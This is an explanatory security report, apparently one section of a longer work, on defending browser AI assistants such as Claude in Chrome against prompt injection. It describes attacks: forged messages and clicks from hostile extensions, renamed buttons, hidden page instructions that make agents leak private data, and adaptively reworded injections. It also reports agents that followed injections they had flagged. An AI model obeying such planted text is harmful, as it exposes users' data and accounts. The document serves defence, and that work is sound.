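LayerX's claim that other extensions cannot reach Claude's panel covers only extensions without special permissions. Chrome normally also stops an extension with the debugger permission from attaching to another extension's pages, but neither LayerX nor Manifold describes testing this on the panel.

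The design also requires the panel's code to come with the extension, because a panel that loads its code from a website can inherit that website's problems, as Gemini's did before Google fixed it. The last requirement is that nothing outside the extension can control how the panel starts. Manifold advises Anthropic to always start the panel in "Ask before acting" mode and to stop reading the permission mode from the panel's address. The Hacker News names three kinds of future mistake that could expose that setting: a message handler that accepts an address, an error in the code that builds the panel, or a cross-site scripting flaw on the extension's options page.

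Scheduled tasks are awkward because they have to run while the user is away. The extension could save the user's permission with the task in its own storage, where websites and other extensions can't write, and apply it only to that task.

### Approvals that are valid once

LayerX recommends that approvals apply to a specific action, use one-time tokens and be impossible to replay. It gives no detailed design, but one could work as follows:

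1. Before a sensitive action, the extension records the type of action, the site, the item, the recipient and the exact content.
2. It adds a random number and an expiry time to the record and displays the details in the side panel.
3. The user's click in the panel approves that number and nothing else.
4. Immediately before acting, the extension compares the action with the record. If the recipient or the content has changed, the approval is void.
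5. The extension then deletes the number, so that nobody can use the approval again.

This would stop the attack in which LayerX repeated a general statement of consent until Claude went ahead, because a message from claude.ai would contain no valid approval, however often a script sent it. The comparison in step 4 also protects against a page that changes after the user has approved.

An approval panel would not necessarily have stopped LayerX's trick with the renamed button in Google Drive. If the extension takes its description from the page, the user sees a request to approve a click on "Request feedback" and has no reason to refuse. The description has to state the effect of the action. This is fairly easy with a connector, where the request to the service specifies the file and the recipient. It is much harder when the assistant clicks buttons on a web page, because the extension may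 have only the button's label and position.

The approval button also has to be out of the attacker's reach. Dispatch's "Allow" buttons were on the claude.ai page, which the attacking script controlled, so checking for genuine clicks there would have been a poor repair. Weizman also reports that an ordinary session on claude.ai could reach the programming interface behind Dispatch, so an attacker might not have needed a button. The approval step would have been better placed in Claude Desktop, on the computer where the command was about to run.

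The services that an assistant uses can provide another check. IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) recommends that they use passkeys and similar login methods, and require fresh confirmation for privileged actions. George Gerchow, an IANS faculty member, notes that LayerX's attacks took data without stealing passwords, because Claude was already working inside the user's session. A stronger login alone would therefore not have helped. The service also has to request confirmation when someone shares a file or exports a mailbox, and it can do this only for actions it treats as sensitive.

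### Protected pages and store review

Chrome does not let extensions run scripts on its internal pages or on the pages of other extensions. Anthropic can't get this protection for claude.ai, which is an ordinary website.

Google and Microsoft can also look for hostile extensions before they reach users, but a publisher can change an extension after it has been reviewed. Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) describes a group called ShadyPanda that published legitimate extensions for seven years, built up a following, and then delivered malicious updates. Reviewers can also miss an interface that an extension loads from its operators' server, as in LayerX's *AiFrame*.

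In a January 2026 campaign that stole ChatGPT accounts, another malicious extension had "featured" status, according to Security Boulevard's *LayerX Discovers Malicious Chrome Extensions Stealing ChatGPT Accounts* (2026).

LayerX expects an extension exploiting ClaudeBleed would probably pass review, but it does not report submitting one. Reviewers who looked for scripts aimed at assistants' websites would also find legitimate prompt managers.

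### Policies that keep extensions off a site

Administrators who manage a company's browsers can stop extensions from interacting with websites they list, which the websites' owners can't do. Google's *Configure ExtensionSettings policy* describes the setting for this, called "runtime_blocked_hosts". According to Chromium's *Extension Settings Full Description*, it stops extensions from inserting scripts, viewing or altering web requests and cookies, and using exceptions to the same-origin policy on those sites.

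An administrator could apply this setting to claude.ai and all its subdomains, for every extension by default. ClaudeBleed and the forged click would fail, because another extension could no longer run a script on the site. Attacks that alter the site's network traffic would fail too. Claude in Chrome may need its own entry that allows it to use claude.ai. The default applies only to extensions without their own entry, so an administrator who writes a separate entry for another extension, such as a password manager, should repeat the block in that entry.

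The setting accepts up to 100 sites and ignores the rest, and it applies to whole sites, not individual pages. Google's *Prevent Chrome extensions from altering webpages* explains that administrators can apply the setting to one department or team, which may help if other employees need a prompt manager on claude.ai.

Blocking other extensions on claude.ai protects only the site from which the assistant accepts commands. Another extension can still write hostile text into a Gmail page or rename a button in Drive, and Claude will see the altered page. An administrator could block extensions on Gmail and Drive as well, but then spelling checkers and other useful extensions would stop working there.

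The policy also covers only managed browsers on Windows, Mac and Linux. It may not help against the version of the Dispatch attack that crosses between computers, because the hostile extension could be in an employee's browser at home.

Other settings in the same policy are useful against particular problems:

- "blocked_permissions" can keep out extensions that ask for the debugger permission, with an exception for the assistant. It is no help against an extension that needs only a content script on claude.ai.
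- "minimum_version_required" disables old versions. A company that set it to 1.0.41 for Claude in Chrome would have protected employees whose copies still had the ShadowPrompt flaw.
- "installation_mode" can block all extensions except those the company has approved, and remove ones that employees have already installed.
- "override_update_url" lets a company supply updates from its own server, and so examine each one first. There is a cost, because Google advises against companies running their own download sites, which can be less secure than the Chrome Web Store.

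### Moving the assistant to a clean profile

People without an administrator can get much of this protection from a separate browser profile, which has its own extensions, cookies and storage. Suppose a user has Claude in Chrome and ten other extensions in one profile, and an update has made one of the ten, a coupon finder with access to all websites, hostile. The user creates a second profile, installs only Claude in Chrome there, logs in to claude.ai, webmail and Google Drive, and then removes Claude in Chrome from the old profile.

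The coupon finder can't run on any page in the new profile, so it can no longer send Claude in Chrome a message or a forged click, put hostile text into the live pages Claude reads, or rename their buttons. A malicious website that the user opens in the old profile can't attack the assistant through a flaw like ShadowPrompt, because the assistant isn't installed there.

Several routes stay open:

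- Hostile text in an email, a shared document or a web page reaches Claude as before, and so does an attack by a malicious site that the user opens in the new profile.
- If the user is still logged in to claude.ai in the old profile, the coupon finder can read and write conversations there. It can also send commands to Claude Desktop if Dispatch is on. That attack runs through the Claude account, so the new profile does not block it. The user would have to log out of claude.ai in every browser with untrusted extensions, or turn Dispatch off.
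- If the user is also logged in to Google in the old profile, the coupon finder can save hostile text in a document, which Claude may later open from the new profile. Nobody has demonstrated this route, but it needs only the access that the coupon finder already has.
- The coupon finder can still read the user's email directly in the old profile. The move protects the assistant but not the mailbox.

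Unwanted extensions may still reach the new profile. If the user syncs extensions in both profiles with the same Google account, Chrome can copy the coupon finder across. An assistant might also install an extension itself, since Microsoft saw agentic browsers download malicious extensions without explicit approval.

Removing the coupon finder would have solved more of these problems than moving the assistant, but the user doesn't know which of the ten extensions is hostile. They can still remove the ones they don't need. Using the illustrative 0.5% chance that any one extension is hostile, cutting the number from ten to four lowers the chance of having at least one hostile extension from 4.9% to 2.0%. The Hacker News advises users to start with extensions that can read or change data on claude.ai.

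### Defences against routes

The table shows what each defence does when it works as intended and is the only one in place. "Limits" means an attack can still begin but does less or succeeds less often. The last column covers attacks like the one on Dispatch.

| Defence | Hostile text that the assistant reads | Message from a neglected subdomain | Another extension's message from claude.ai | Scripted click on claude.ai | Commands to the computer through the Claude account |
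|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-origin rule | No effect | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Extension identifiers only, no websites | No effect | Stops | Stops | No effect | No effect |
| Fixed task list | No effect | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect |
| Token held by the page | No effect | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Check for genuine clicks | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops, except with the debugger permission | No effect |
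| Requests only in the extension's panel | No effect | Stops | Stops | Stops | No effect |
| One-time approval, outside the web page | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits, if Claude Desktop displays it |
| Fresh confirmation by the service | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect on local commands |
| Company policy blocking extensions on claude.ai | No effect | No effect | Stops | Stops | Stops extensions in managed browsers only |
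| Separate profile for the assistant | Limits | Limits | Stops | Stops | No effect while other profiles stay logged in |
| Store review and fewer extensions | Limits text added by extensions | No effect | Limits | Limits | Limits |

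## Limiting what an injected assistant can do

Even after an assistant starts following a hostile instruction, designers can still restrict which data it carries between sites, which tools it combines and which actions it completes. Researchers have built several such designs, nearly always to defend against hostile websites or tools. A hostile extension is harder to guard against because it can add text to pages that the design treats as trusted.

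### A same-origin policy for the assistant

An assistant can carry data between sites that the same-origin policy keeps apart, because it reads both with the user's permission. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the policy to cover this. Its rule forbids software from transferring data from one page (the source) to a page of a different origin (the sink) without the user's authorisation. A user who copies an address from one tab to another by hand doesn't break the rule.

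To measure how often assistants leak private data from one site to another, Wang and colleagues built SOPBench, a benchmark that imitates ten kinds of source site, which hold private data, such as banks, pharmacies and webmail. It also imitates five sink sites, where a leak would reach other people: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. In each run, the user asks the assistant for help with something private on a source page, then opens a sink page and makes a harmless request, such as replying to a comment. Text planted on the sink page tells the assistant to include the private data, which is still in its context. A run counts as a leak only if the assistant writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

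The tests covered two older research agents (VisualWebArena and SeeAct), the open-source browser BrowserOS, and the commercial browsers Comet and Atlas. The researchers had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they ran each of the 50 source-sink combinations only three times. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Leak rates varied widely by sink. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms but in 12 of 30 on GitHub. An attacker can control an entire form, but on GitHub they can usually only add an issue or a comment. Models may also be less likely to treat a form with fields for personal details as an attack, since many legitimate forms have them. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked on almost every form, but on Reddit its rate ranged from 3% to 42%, depending on the source. A program that kept rewording the attack raised the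 Reddit range to between 31% and 73%.

Wang and colleagues also report leaks in 100% of runs with no attacker, where the sink page contained a frame displaying a private page from another site. The user asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box, and the summary included the private page. This figure overstates the practical risk, because real banks and mail services commonly refuse to load inside another site's frame. When BrowserOS visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained an attack, it leaked nothing.

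### One request under the rule

SOPGuard, the remedy that Wang and colleagues added to BrowserOS, is a form of information-flow control. It tracks where data came from and restricts where the data may go. A database beside the conversation stores each piece of text with its set of origins and a list of the earlier pieces it draws on. If a new text draws on several earlier ones, its set is the union of theirs:

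origins(new text) = origins(text 1) ∪ origins(text 2) ∪ …

The agent may write a text on a page without asking only if the set contains no origin other than the page's own.

Suppose a user is on a shop's website and asks their browser assistant when a parcel will arrive. The user then opens a camping forum and asks the assistant to answer someone's question about tents. The thread contains a hidden instruction for assistants to include the user's home address in the reply.

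1. The assistant reads the order page, and SOPGuard stores the text with the origin https://shop.example.
2. The assistant answers "Thursday". The answer draws on the order page, so it gets the same origin.
3. The assistant reads the thread, which SOPGuard stores with the origin https://forum.example.
4. The hidden instruction works. The assistant drafts a reply with advice from the thread and the address from the order page, and the draft gets both origins.
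5. The assistant tries to type the draft into the forum. The shop's origin differs from the forum's, so SOPGuard pauses the action and displays a warning that names the two sites.
6. If the user refuses, the assistant posts nothing. If the draft had contained only the advice, its sole origin would have been the forum, and the assistant would have posted it without a warning.

The model failed at step 4, but SOPGuard needed only the source of the address and did not have to identify the instruction as hostile.

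That knowledge is the weak point, because SOPGuard relies on the agent's own model to identify which earlier texts a draft used. Giving every draft the origins of all pages read so far would be simpler, but SOPGuard would then also warn about the honest reply on tents. Wang and colleagues scored the models' choices against human labels, with 1 meaning a perfect match. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 with up to ten origins, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate.

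An attacker can target this step with text that leads the model to name the wrong source. In 100 test cases, such attacks raised the leak rate only slightly, and the automated version needed many more attempts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

On SOPBench, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero. But a transfer that the user approves doesn't count as a violation, so this result doesn't show how often people would approve a bad transfer. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer with SOPGuard, and the extra model calls cost money, though Wang and colleagues don't say how much.

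BrowserOS showed no statistically significant loss of ability with SOPGuard on four sets of tasks. On three of these, it often failed even without SOPGuard, which makes a small loss hard to detect. With GPT-5.4, it scored 0.328 on one set without SOPGuard and 0.324 with it.

SOPGuard can interrupt ordinary work. If someone asks an assistant to summarise an article and email the summary, SOPGuard still requires them to confirm the transfer of text from the news site to the mail site, even though they requested it. People who see many such warnings may stop reading them.

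The rule also permits some of the thefts described earlier. When LayerX made Claude summarise the inbox and email the summary to an outsider, Claude read from and wrote to the same mail site, so no text crossed between origins. Sharing a Drive file with a stranger doesn't copy the file's text to another site either. SOPGuard checks text when the agent types it or fills in a field, which suggests it could miss data that leaves inside a web address, as in Zenity's attack on Comet, unless the browser checks addresses too.

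### Keeping each app in its own compartment

An origin rule lets the assistant read everything into one context but restricts what it writes. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) instead separates the contexts of the third-party apps an assistant uses, such as a mail app and a cloud drive. It is the closest academic design to a defence against injections spreading between browser add-ons.

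In IsolateGPT, every app runs in its own compartment, called a spoke, with its own copy of the language model and its own memory. Spokes can't contact each other directly and must communicate through a central hub. Both ends of this connection run ordinary code without a language model, so prompt injection doesn't work on them.

If the user asks the assistant to email a report that is stored in the cloud drive, the request proceeds as follows:

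1. The hub makes a plan from the user's request and the descriptions of the available apps, and chooses the mail app.
2. With the user's permission, the hub gives the mail spoke the request and the data it needs.
3. The mail spoke works out that it needs a file. It asks the hub for that function, without learning whether the user has an app that provides it.
4. The hub replies with the exact format for such a request and for the answer.
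5. The mail spoke fills in the request. The hub passes it to the drive spoke if the user consents.
6. The drive spoke returns the file in the agreed format, again with the user's consent.

The hub also compares the request in step 3 with its own plan. If the plan did not include the cloud drive, the permission request contains a warning.

The fixed formats would presumably also hinder an instruction that copies itself, since an app that may return only a date can't pass a paragraph of hostile text to the next app. But mail and documents need free text, which IsolateGPT leaves the user to inspect. Wu and colleagues say they know of no foolproof way to detect hostile text automatically.

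Using OpenAI's GPT-4, Wu and colleagues tested 1,598 attacks in which apps tried to control each other or steal data. In a comparison system without compartments, 20.2% succeeded. In IsolateGPT, which keeps apps in separate compartments, 7.6% led to a permission request, each with a warning. Wu and colleagues don't give a success rate for IsolateGPT because an attack succeeds only if the user grants permission.

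The two systems performed equally well on ordinary tasks, with 95% of final answers correct when several apps had to work together. IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer than the other system for 75.73% of requests.

Users lost some convenience. In one test, the user had told a health app their name, date of birth and recent heart surgery, and later booked a flight. The system without compartments passed all of this to the travel app. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first, and after the user refused, the travel app reported that it needed more information, which the user would have had to type in.

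The compartments also don't protect an app from the text it reads. A hostile email can still take over the mail app, though the hijacked app can't reach the cloud drive without permission. IsolateGPT asks the user before an app does something irreversible, such as sending an email.

A year later, *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated three attacks on IsolateGPT. In two, a malicious app returned output that disrupted or hijacked the hub's handling of the task. In the third, the app's description manipulated the plan. IsolateGPT treats these descriptions as trusted on the assumption that an app store has reviewed them. That assumption is weak for add-ons, because browser stores have reviewed and even recommended extensions that turned out to be hostile.

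### Planning before reading

The attacks on IsolateGPT worked because apps could influence the plan. ACE, the replacement that Li and colleagues propose, makes the plan before any app is involved. A model first writes an abstract plan, such as "find the file, then send it", from the user's request alone. The system assigns an installed app to each step. A program then checks the complete plan against rules about which data may reach which app, and rejects the plan if it breaks a rule. The apps run only after the plan passes this check, and each runs in isolation.

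In ACE, an app's output can change the data that a later step uses, but it can't add a step. Li and colleagues report that ACE stopped every attack in InjecAgent, a standard set of prompt injection tests, and all three of their own attacks.

CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), applies the same idea to individual pieces of data. A planning model that receives only the user's request writes a short program. A separate reading model, which can't use tools, extracts details from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each action, it checks these records against a security policy.

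Suppose the user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting." The program fetches the meeting notes, has the reading model extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it. A hostile sentence in the notes can't make CaMeL delete files, because the program contains no such step, but it can make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The policy then has to block the email, for instance because the new recipient isn't allowed to read the document.

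On AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated mail, banking and travel tools, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL typically needed two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and vendors charge for. It also doesn't prevent a hostile document from making its own summary misleading, because returning a misleading summary doesn't depart from the program's instruction to produce one.

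Planning first is awkward in a browser because the right next click often depends on what the page displays. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tries to solve this by having the planner write out every branch in advance, such as what to do if a login page appears. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, this approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

The same work describes branch steering, an attack in which someone alters the screen so that the agent takes a wrong branch that its plan permits. LayerX's trick of giving Google Drive's sharing button a harmless name was similar, because Claude clicked the button that the prompt named.

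### Limits enforced in the browser

Policies and approval requests for a browser assistant both depend on identifying what an action does, which is difficult from clicks alone. Vardanyan notes that Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw much of their interface as a single image, so the DOM doesn't contain separate buttons for a rule to refer to.

*ceLLMate* (2025) checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. A website publishes a map that matches these requests to actions such as "send a message" or "change the delivery address", along with rules about what assistants may do there. For each task, a model selects suitable limits based on what the user asked for. If the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, ceLLMate can block the request that would send an email, whatever the assistant clicked.

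ceLLMate runs as a browser extension, and its developers call the added delay negligible. But websites have to write and maintain the maps, and a model still chooses the limits, which may be too loose to block an attack or too strict for the assistant to complete its task.

Google can build such limits into Chrome itself. In December 2025 it described several for Gemini's agent, including origin sets, which restrict the agent to sites relevant to the task. One list contains origins the agent may only read, and another contains those where it may also click and type. A separate function, which is not exposed to the content of web pages, controls whether a site is added. Chrome does not show the agent content from any other origin, even in a frame on an allowed page.

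To summarise an article and email it, the agent would need to read the news site and act on the mail site. An instruction in the article to open Google Drive would fail unless the function added Drive to the set. Under SOPGuard, the agent could open Drive and would be checked only when it tried to write the data elsewhere.

The other limit is an independent check of each action, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic. After the agent proposes an action, a second model judges whether it serves the user's goal and can veto it if it doesn't. This model receives only a description of the action, not the page, so hostile text on the page can't reach it directly. Google's announcement gave no figures for how many attacks these limits stop.

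### Detecting hostile text

The designs above accept that the model will sometimes obey a hostile instruction. A detector instead tries to remove the hostile page before the model reads it. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on pairs of web pages that are identical except that one contains an injection. The dataset has 38,675 pairs, and the tests used a portion held out of training. Of the injections, 32,187 come from real pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity.

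Chen and colleagues also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. The table compares it with general models instructed to act as detectors. Half of the test pages contain an injection, so the detection rates can be calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 is less exact because the model refused to judge some pages.

| Detector | Form of the page | Injections detected | Clean pages flagged |
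|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | 98% | 1.35% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Plain text with simple formatting | 94% | 7.40% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Accessibility tree | 92% | 5.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 97% | 14.32% |
| GPT-5.5 | HTML | 98% | 20.99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML | about 80% | 4.03% |

A detector that flags one clean page in seven would make an assistant hard to use. BrowseSafe-Guard does much better, but it has an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection as the test. The collection is also biased towards recognisable injections, because the researchers found them with a classifier and a list of typical phrases.

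When attacks are rare, even a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1.35% raises mostly false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages in every million in their web archive. In a million such pages, BrowseSafe-Guard would flag those eight and about 13,500 clean ones, so only one flag in roughly 1,700 would be correct. Ordinary pages may be easier to judge than the clean pages in this benchmark, which come from sites that attracted attacks. But even if the false-alarm rate on ordinary pages were a hundred times lower, false alarms would outnumber real injections by about 17 to one.

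Perplexity's own data suggest something similar. Over the year, its agent's classifier flagged about 603,000 pages, and the researchers added roughly 550,000 that contained phrases typical of injections. Three models then voted on whether each page contained a working injection, and only 58,036 pages passed. By this stricter standard, most of the classifier's flags were false alarms, though the vote may also have rejected some real injections.

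Results also vary between studies. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on SOPBench. The original BrowseSafe, the predecessor of Chen and colleagues' work, missed between 41% and 64% of the pages with injections, depending on the site. WebSentinel missed at most 1% but flagged up to 44% of clean pages.

A model that can recognise an injection may still obey it. Chen and colleagues asked the same models to judge the pages and, in a separate test, to carry out a task on them. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack in the other test. Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged and followed the injection on 15.83% of pages, compared with 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra. The count includes partial obedience, so the attacker didn't necessarily achieve their goal each time. The results still show that a vendor can't measure an assistant's resistance by asking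 the model to spot attacks.

The hardest test is an attacker who learns from failed attempts. In 1,024 tasks, Chen and colleagues let a program revise the injection up to 64 times, using feedback from the agent. Revision raised the success rate from 0.49% to 65.23% of tasks against GPT-5.5, and from 2.05% to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks that had to make the agent change something, for example by sending a message, succeeded less often than those that only had to distort its answer.

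They repeated the test with Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite model, with and without BrowseSafe-Guard:

| Measure | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injections succeed | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Revised injections succeed within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Revised injections succeed within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| The agent completes tasks on clean pages | 97.85% | 91.21% |

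The detector blocked 94.53% of the original injections, but the attacker usually found wording that it missed within 64 attempts. Of the 862 successful attacks against the protected agent, 848 were on pages that the detector had let through. Such a detector is useful against copied attacks, which make up most attacks on the live web, and it slows a patient attacker. Vardanyan considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable for an agent that can access a user's bank, email and company systems.

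### When another extension wrote the text

None of the tests by Wang, Wu, Li or Chen and their colleagues placed a second browser extension beside the assistant. Wu and Li did include hostile apps, which are similar, but those apps communicated with the assistant through a channel the system controlled. A browser extension can instead write on the page the assistant is about to read, and we can only infer how each design would cope with this.

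Suppose a user asks the assistant to email the new lease to their landlord, whose address is in an earlier message. A hostile extension with access to the mail site replaces the landlord's address on the page with the attacker's. The assistant reads the false address and types it into a new email.

SOPGuard labels text by the address of the page, so it attributes the text to the mail site. This label is wrong because the mail service never sent the text. The assistant then writes the text to the mail site without breaking the rule.

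The error matters less when private data moves between sites. If the extension plants an instruction on the forum to post the user's home address, SOPGuard still labels the address as coming from the shop and displays its warning. Origin labels can therefore protect data even when they misidentify who wrote an instruction, but they don't help the assistant decide which text on a page to believe.

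A forged request, as in ClaudeBleed, leaves even less to check. SOPGuard labels what the agent reads from pages, and a prompt doesn't come from a page. An address in the attacker's prompt would therefore have no origin, and SOPGuard would let the assistant type it anywhere. Designs that plan first have a similar problem because they trust only the user's request, so CaMeL would write a program to carry out the attacker's prompt.

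Compartments rely on hostile text arriving through one app at a time. If a browser assistant kept a separate context for each site, an extension confined to the mail site could take over only the mail compartment. An extension with access to all sites could write to every compartment at once. The hub would then receive requests from several apps, with no basis for connecting them, and each request could look normal.

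Each design in the table faces the same test, in which the extension plants text on a page the user trusts and the user's request is genuine. The entries in the middle column are inferences.

| Design | What the planted text could still do | What the design records about its source |
|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | Misdirect an action within one site | The page's origin |
| IsolateGPT | Take over the compartment that reads the page | The app that returned the text |
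| ACE | Change the data used in a planned step | The app that returned the text |
| CaMeL | Change a value, if the policy permits the resulting action | The tool and the source it reports |
| ceLLMate | Cause any request that the task's limits allow | Nothing, since it checks requests |
| Chrome's origin sets and action check | Misuse an allowed site, if the action looks reasonable | The page's origin |
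| BrowseSafe-Guard | Anything the agent can do, if the wording escapes detection | Nothing, since it judges only the content |

None of these designs records which extension wrote a piece of text. This matters least for ceLLMate, which can block an email that the task doesn't require, regardless of where the instruction to send it came from. In the landlord example, though, the task does require an email, so a limit on sending would have to specify the correct recipient. The user could supply the address in the request, or the assistant could take it from a contact list obtained directly from the mail service.

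Detectors also ignore who wrote the text, but that doesn't help with the false address, because nothing in it resembles an instruction. An extension can also watch what the assistant types or clicks on the page and reword its own text in response, so Chen and colleagues' results with repeated attempts are probably a better guide to this attacker than their results with fixed injections. Some of their "real" injections may have come from extensions, because the agent read pages in users' browsers. The benchmark records each injection's goal and its position on the page, but not who wrote it.

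A browser can record whether each element of a page came from the publisher or an extension. Arshad, Kharraz and Robertson (2016) modified Chromium to do this in a prototype called OriginTracer, which they built to expose extensions that inserted advertisements. They reported a modest loss of speed. ACE, which Robertson also worked on, has no such tracking.

An assistant could use records like these to treat an extension's text as coming from that extension, even when it appears on the mail site. Anthropic couldn't add them from inside Claude in Chrome, which reads the DOM after other extensions have changed it. Google could add them in Chrome, but it would have to decide how to handle translation tools, which legitimately replace every sentence on a page. If the assistant distrusted all text from extensions, it could no longer help someone who reads the web through a translator. Google would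 also need a way to preserve the records when the assistant works from a screenshot, which contains only pixels.
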